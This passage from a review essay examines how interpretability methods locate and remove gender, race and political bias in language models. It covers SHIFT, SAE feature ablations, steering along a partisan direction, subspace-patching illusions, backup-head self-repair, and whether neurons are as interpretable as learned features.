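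But removing 4 of 64 dimensions should do less damage than removing all 64, whichever four they are. Removing four random directions from the same heads would show whether ROBIN's directions matter, but Jahan doesn't report this control. The gap also shrinks if an edit makes both pronouns less likely without changing the ratio between them. Such an edit might hardly change perplexity on Wikipedia text, since these pronouns are a small share of the words.

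The four directions probably represent the gender stated by the pronoun rather than a stereotype, because ROBIN estimates them at the pronoun, where the model has already read "he" or "she". Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and test the result, and notes that the repair may be specialised to those sentences. After the repair, the preference for stereotyped sentences on StereoSet rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points in all four models. Jahan presents ROBIN as a way to find candidate locations, not as a causal explanation.

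### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested features on a task with a known unwanted signal. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could learn either profession or gender, and it mostly learned gender.

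Their method, SHIFT, finds the features that most affect the classifier's answer. A human reviewer marks those unrelated to the profession, such as features that respond to gendered words, and the researchers ablate them. The table shows how often the classifier's answer matched each person's profession and how often it matched their gender on balanced data, where a classifier that ignores gender should match gender 50% of the time. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy of the four groups: male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

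| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Best-case removal of neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retrained classifier provides the best evidence that the method found most of the gender signal. Gender still predicted profession perfectly in its training data, so the classifier could have relied on gender again if the remaining features had carried it in an easily usable form. But its predictions matched gender only 52% of the time.

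*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results on the same kind of task with fewer features, so a successful removal may include features that didn't need to be removed. Both studies also located gender information that a classifier trained on top of the model used. The model itself might use different features when it predicts "she" or "he".

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), by Karvonen and Marks, applies internal interventions to hiring, which is a harder test because the model makes the decision. But hiring is easier than predicting pronouns in one respect, because an applicant's race or sex should never affect the decision. An intervention that erases stated gender along with the stereotype therefore does the decision no harm, and it could make the model fairer without showing where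 either comes from.

### Can a model lose a stereotype and still recognise gender?

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, studied this question in Gemma-2-9B. They had the model label names by gender or race to test legitimate recognition, and label professions the same way to test stereotyping. For professions, they measured bias as the KL divergence between the model's labels and an even split. They ablated 100 SAE features per layer, choosing either those with the largest estimated effect on the answer (attribution) or those whose activity best tracked a demographic label (correlation).

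Ablating the attribution features for gendered names reduced gender bias in professions by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. For race, the same method reduced bias by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%. But ablating only the race features that both methods had selected could nearly double race bias, and ablating the correlation features for race and profession reduced accuracy on names by 14.5%.

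Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition are mechanistically independent. Their results show that a model can lose some of its bias while recognising names about as well as before. But about 94% of the measured gender bias and two-thirds of the race bias remained, and the features behind this remaining bias may also be the ones the model needs to recognise names. Gender bias stayed the same for nearly all professions and fell for a few, such as cook and CEO. Race bias fell for engineers and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters.

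The education results show that a feature doesn't necessarily restrain bias just because ablating it raises bias. Shan and Mueller compared the model's answers about which degree each job requires with US labour statistics. Ablating the attribution features raised the measured bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for most jobs, which was further from the statistics. The features had apparently helped it tell the jobs apart. Ablating the correlation features lowered education bias by 30.7%.

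### The same model, a different dictionary

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) selected features that responded differently to a stereotyped answer and a control answer in questions about age, disability, gender and three other categories. They ablated these features one at a time and measured the effect on a separate set of stereotypes in English, Spanish and Dutch. They used four sets of autoencoders, two of which other researchers had trained on the same model.

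| Autoencoders | Model | Features active at once | Average change in bias | Tests in which bias fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | −0.0553 | 62.5% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama 3.1 8B | About 10,827 | +0.0002 | 43.4% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma 2 9B | About 158 | −0.0156 | 58.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3 8B | About 26,893 | −0.0008 | 50.6% |

The two Llama rows describe the same model, so their difference can't come from how the model produces stereotypes. In Llama-Multi, about a third of the 32,768 features are active at once, and removing one probably changes little. A researcher who used only that set might conclude that the bias is highly redundant, while one who used only Llama-Scope might report many features that promote it.

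The direction of the effect also varied. In Llama-Scope, ablations increased bias about disability by 0.280 on average, while in Gemma-Scope they reduced it by 0.090. Some of these changes may come from losing the autoencoder's reconstruction error $\epsilon$ rather than from the selected features. The researchers' formula replaces the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which discards $\epsilon$, whereas Marks and colleagues keep it as part of the model. The comparison includes the effect of this loss unless the baseline also runs through the autoencoder.

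Between 6% and 18% of the features had similar effects across languages, and none had similar effects across categories. The researchers counted a feature's effects as similar if their standard deviation was less than half their average size. A feature with no real effect would usually fail this test, because the standard deviation of random errors is about equal to their average size. The result is therefore good evidence that these features aren't general "bias features", but weaker evidence that each one is specific to a particular category.

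### Steering a model's politics

Being able to steer a model with a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses it. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained classifiers on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, a single direction ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time.

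Tam then steered the model along this direction on 150 political prompts, using changes of 15% to 30% of the activation's length. After "Medicare for All would", steering left produced praise for "comprehensive health insurance coverage" and steering right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". On a prompt about where in the US to move, steering left produced recommendations for cities like Portland and Seattle, and steering right produced recommendations for cities like Omaha and Tulsa. The outputs also included made-up quotations attributed to real politicians. Contrary to the expected pattern, steering right on "Repealing Obamacare would" produced warnings about higher costs for patients.

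These experiments show that later layers respond to the direction in politically meaningful ways. They don't test Tam's suggestion that the model infers a user's party and adjusts its answers through the direction, because the prompts contain no information about the user. A more direct test would add cues about the user's party, patch only the value along the direction from a Republican user's prompt into a Democratic user's, and check whether the answer changes. Steering by the same amount along random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to this direction.

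Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model needs it. The results were mixed. The completion about Bernie Sanders was neutral, but the one about "Medicare for All" described it as "a step back for patient care", and the one about repealing Obamacare leaned left. Tam's examples don't include the unmodified completions, so readers can't tell how much the removal changed each one. Tam offers several possible explanations for the remaining slant, including that the model encodes partisanship in more than one direction and that later layers restore what was removed.

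Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later layers predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. This fits the distinction between steering and normal use, because those connections determine what a direction does once it is active, while earlier layers determine whether an ordinary prompt activates it.

### A direction can work without being used

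*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how even patching natural values along a direction can mislead. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, $(a, b)$. The value of $a$ is 1 after "The nurse said that" and −1 after "The engineer said that", but no later component uses it. Later layers add $2b$ to the bias margin, but $b$ is 0 on both prompts, so the component doesn't affect the margin in either run.

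Now let $v$ point diagonally between the two coordinate axes, so that $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The table shows the results of patching values from the engineer prompt into the nurse run.

| What the researcher patches | Component's output | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole output | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction $v$ | (0, −1) | −2 |

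The first coordinate differs between the prompts, and the second can affect the output. The patch carries the difference from the first into the second, which activates a pathway that the model never uses on these prompts.

Removing the direction can be just as misleading. It changes the nurse output from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the margin by 1, and the engineer output from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5), which raises the margin by 1. If other components had produced margins of +1 for nurse and −1 for engineer, both would become 0, and the stereotype would disappear even though this component contributed nothing to it.

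The study found this illusion in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The researchers used an optimiser to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

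They expect the illusion to be common, because it can arise in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed a recalled fact when patched, and they proved that each such patch corresponds to a small edit of the layer's weights. The illusion may therefore explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

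Finding a faithful direction is still possible. In the residual stream after layer 8, the optimiser found one that reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. The figure was still 127.5% after the researchers removed the part that the name movers couldn't read. They recommend several checks:

- Search in the residual stream, where all information passing to later layers can be patched, rather than inside a single MLP layer.
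- Compare the result with patching the whole component, since a direction that works when the component doesn't is suspicious.
- Remove the part of the direction that later components can't read, and see whether the effect survives.
- Find out which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read it.

How a researcher finds a direction also affects the risk. In the two-number example, ROBIN's procedure would select the first coordinate because only that coordinate changes between the prompts, but removing it would have no effect. An optimiser that searches for a change in the output would tend to select the diagonal.

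### Does a smaller cut avoid self-repair?

Removing only a gender direction from a head leaves the rest of its output in place, so whether a backup head responds depends on which part of that output activates it. In the constructed model, K is the backup for P and the nurse margin is 1.32. If K responds to the gender signal in P's output, removing that signal activates K just as removing the whole head would, and the margin is 0.96. If K responds to a different part of the output, one that indicates P has already acted, K remains mostly inactive and the margin falls to 0.12.

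The result also depends on where the researcher removes the direction. Removing it from the residual stream between P and K has the same result as removing it from P, because K can write it again. Removing it after K eliminates both contributions and brings the margin to 0. This avoids the repair, but it shows only that the gender signal passes through that point, not which head produced it. After "My sister said that", it would also remove any correct gender signal that uses the same direction.

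Tam removed the partisan signal at layer 18, which left 13 later layers that could restore it, but didn't test whether they did. Tumurchuluun and colleagues acknowledge that their single-feature ablations don't account for redundant pathways. None of these studies searched again for features that became active after an ablation, although Gong and colleagues did this for heads.

Marks and colleagues provide some evidence that ablating a set of features can leave few other components able to compensate. In Pythia-70M, ablating only a few features from their circuits for subject–verb agreement eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even with everything else intact. They had to ablate hundreds of neurons to get the same effect. But their circuits include features of the residual stream, which every later component reads, so the result may depend as much on the location of the ablated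 features as on their number. The task also tested grammar rather than social bias.

### Are neurons good enough?

Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 features to explain most of Pythia-70M's performance on agreement, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. They counted any single coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons inside MLP layers give circuits as sparse as SAE features do. Some of the apparent advantage of features may therefore come from the kind of neuron they were compared with.

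The case for neurons became stronger in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable without a second network to untangle them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

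A neuron can have one clear output and still serve several purposes. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found one that adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron that adds "she" could respond to both "nurse" and "my sister". Ablating it would then weaken both the stereotype and the correct use of gender, as happened when Veloso and Schütze zeroed 50 neurons in the base version of the same model.

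Neurons are also numerous. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes them as sparse. In one of its tests, a model kept nearly all its predictive ability with about 8% of the neurons in its selected parts active on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

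Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. If models store stereotypes the same way, ablating neurons one at a time will rarely change a biased answer, even when each neuron's contribution is easy to understand.
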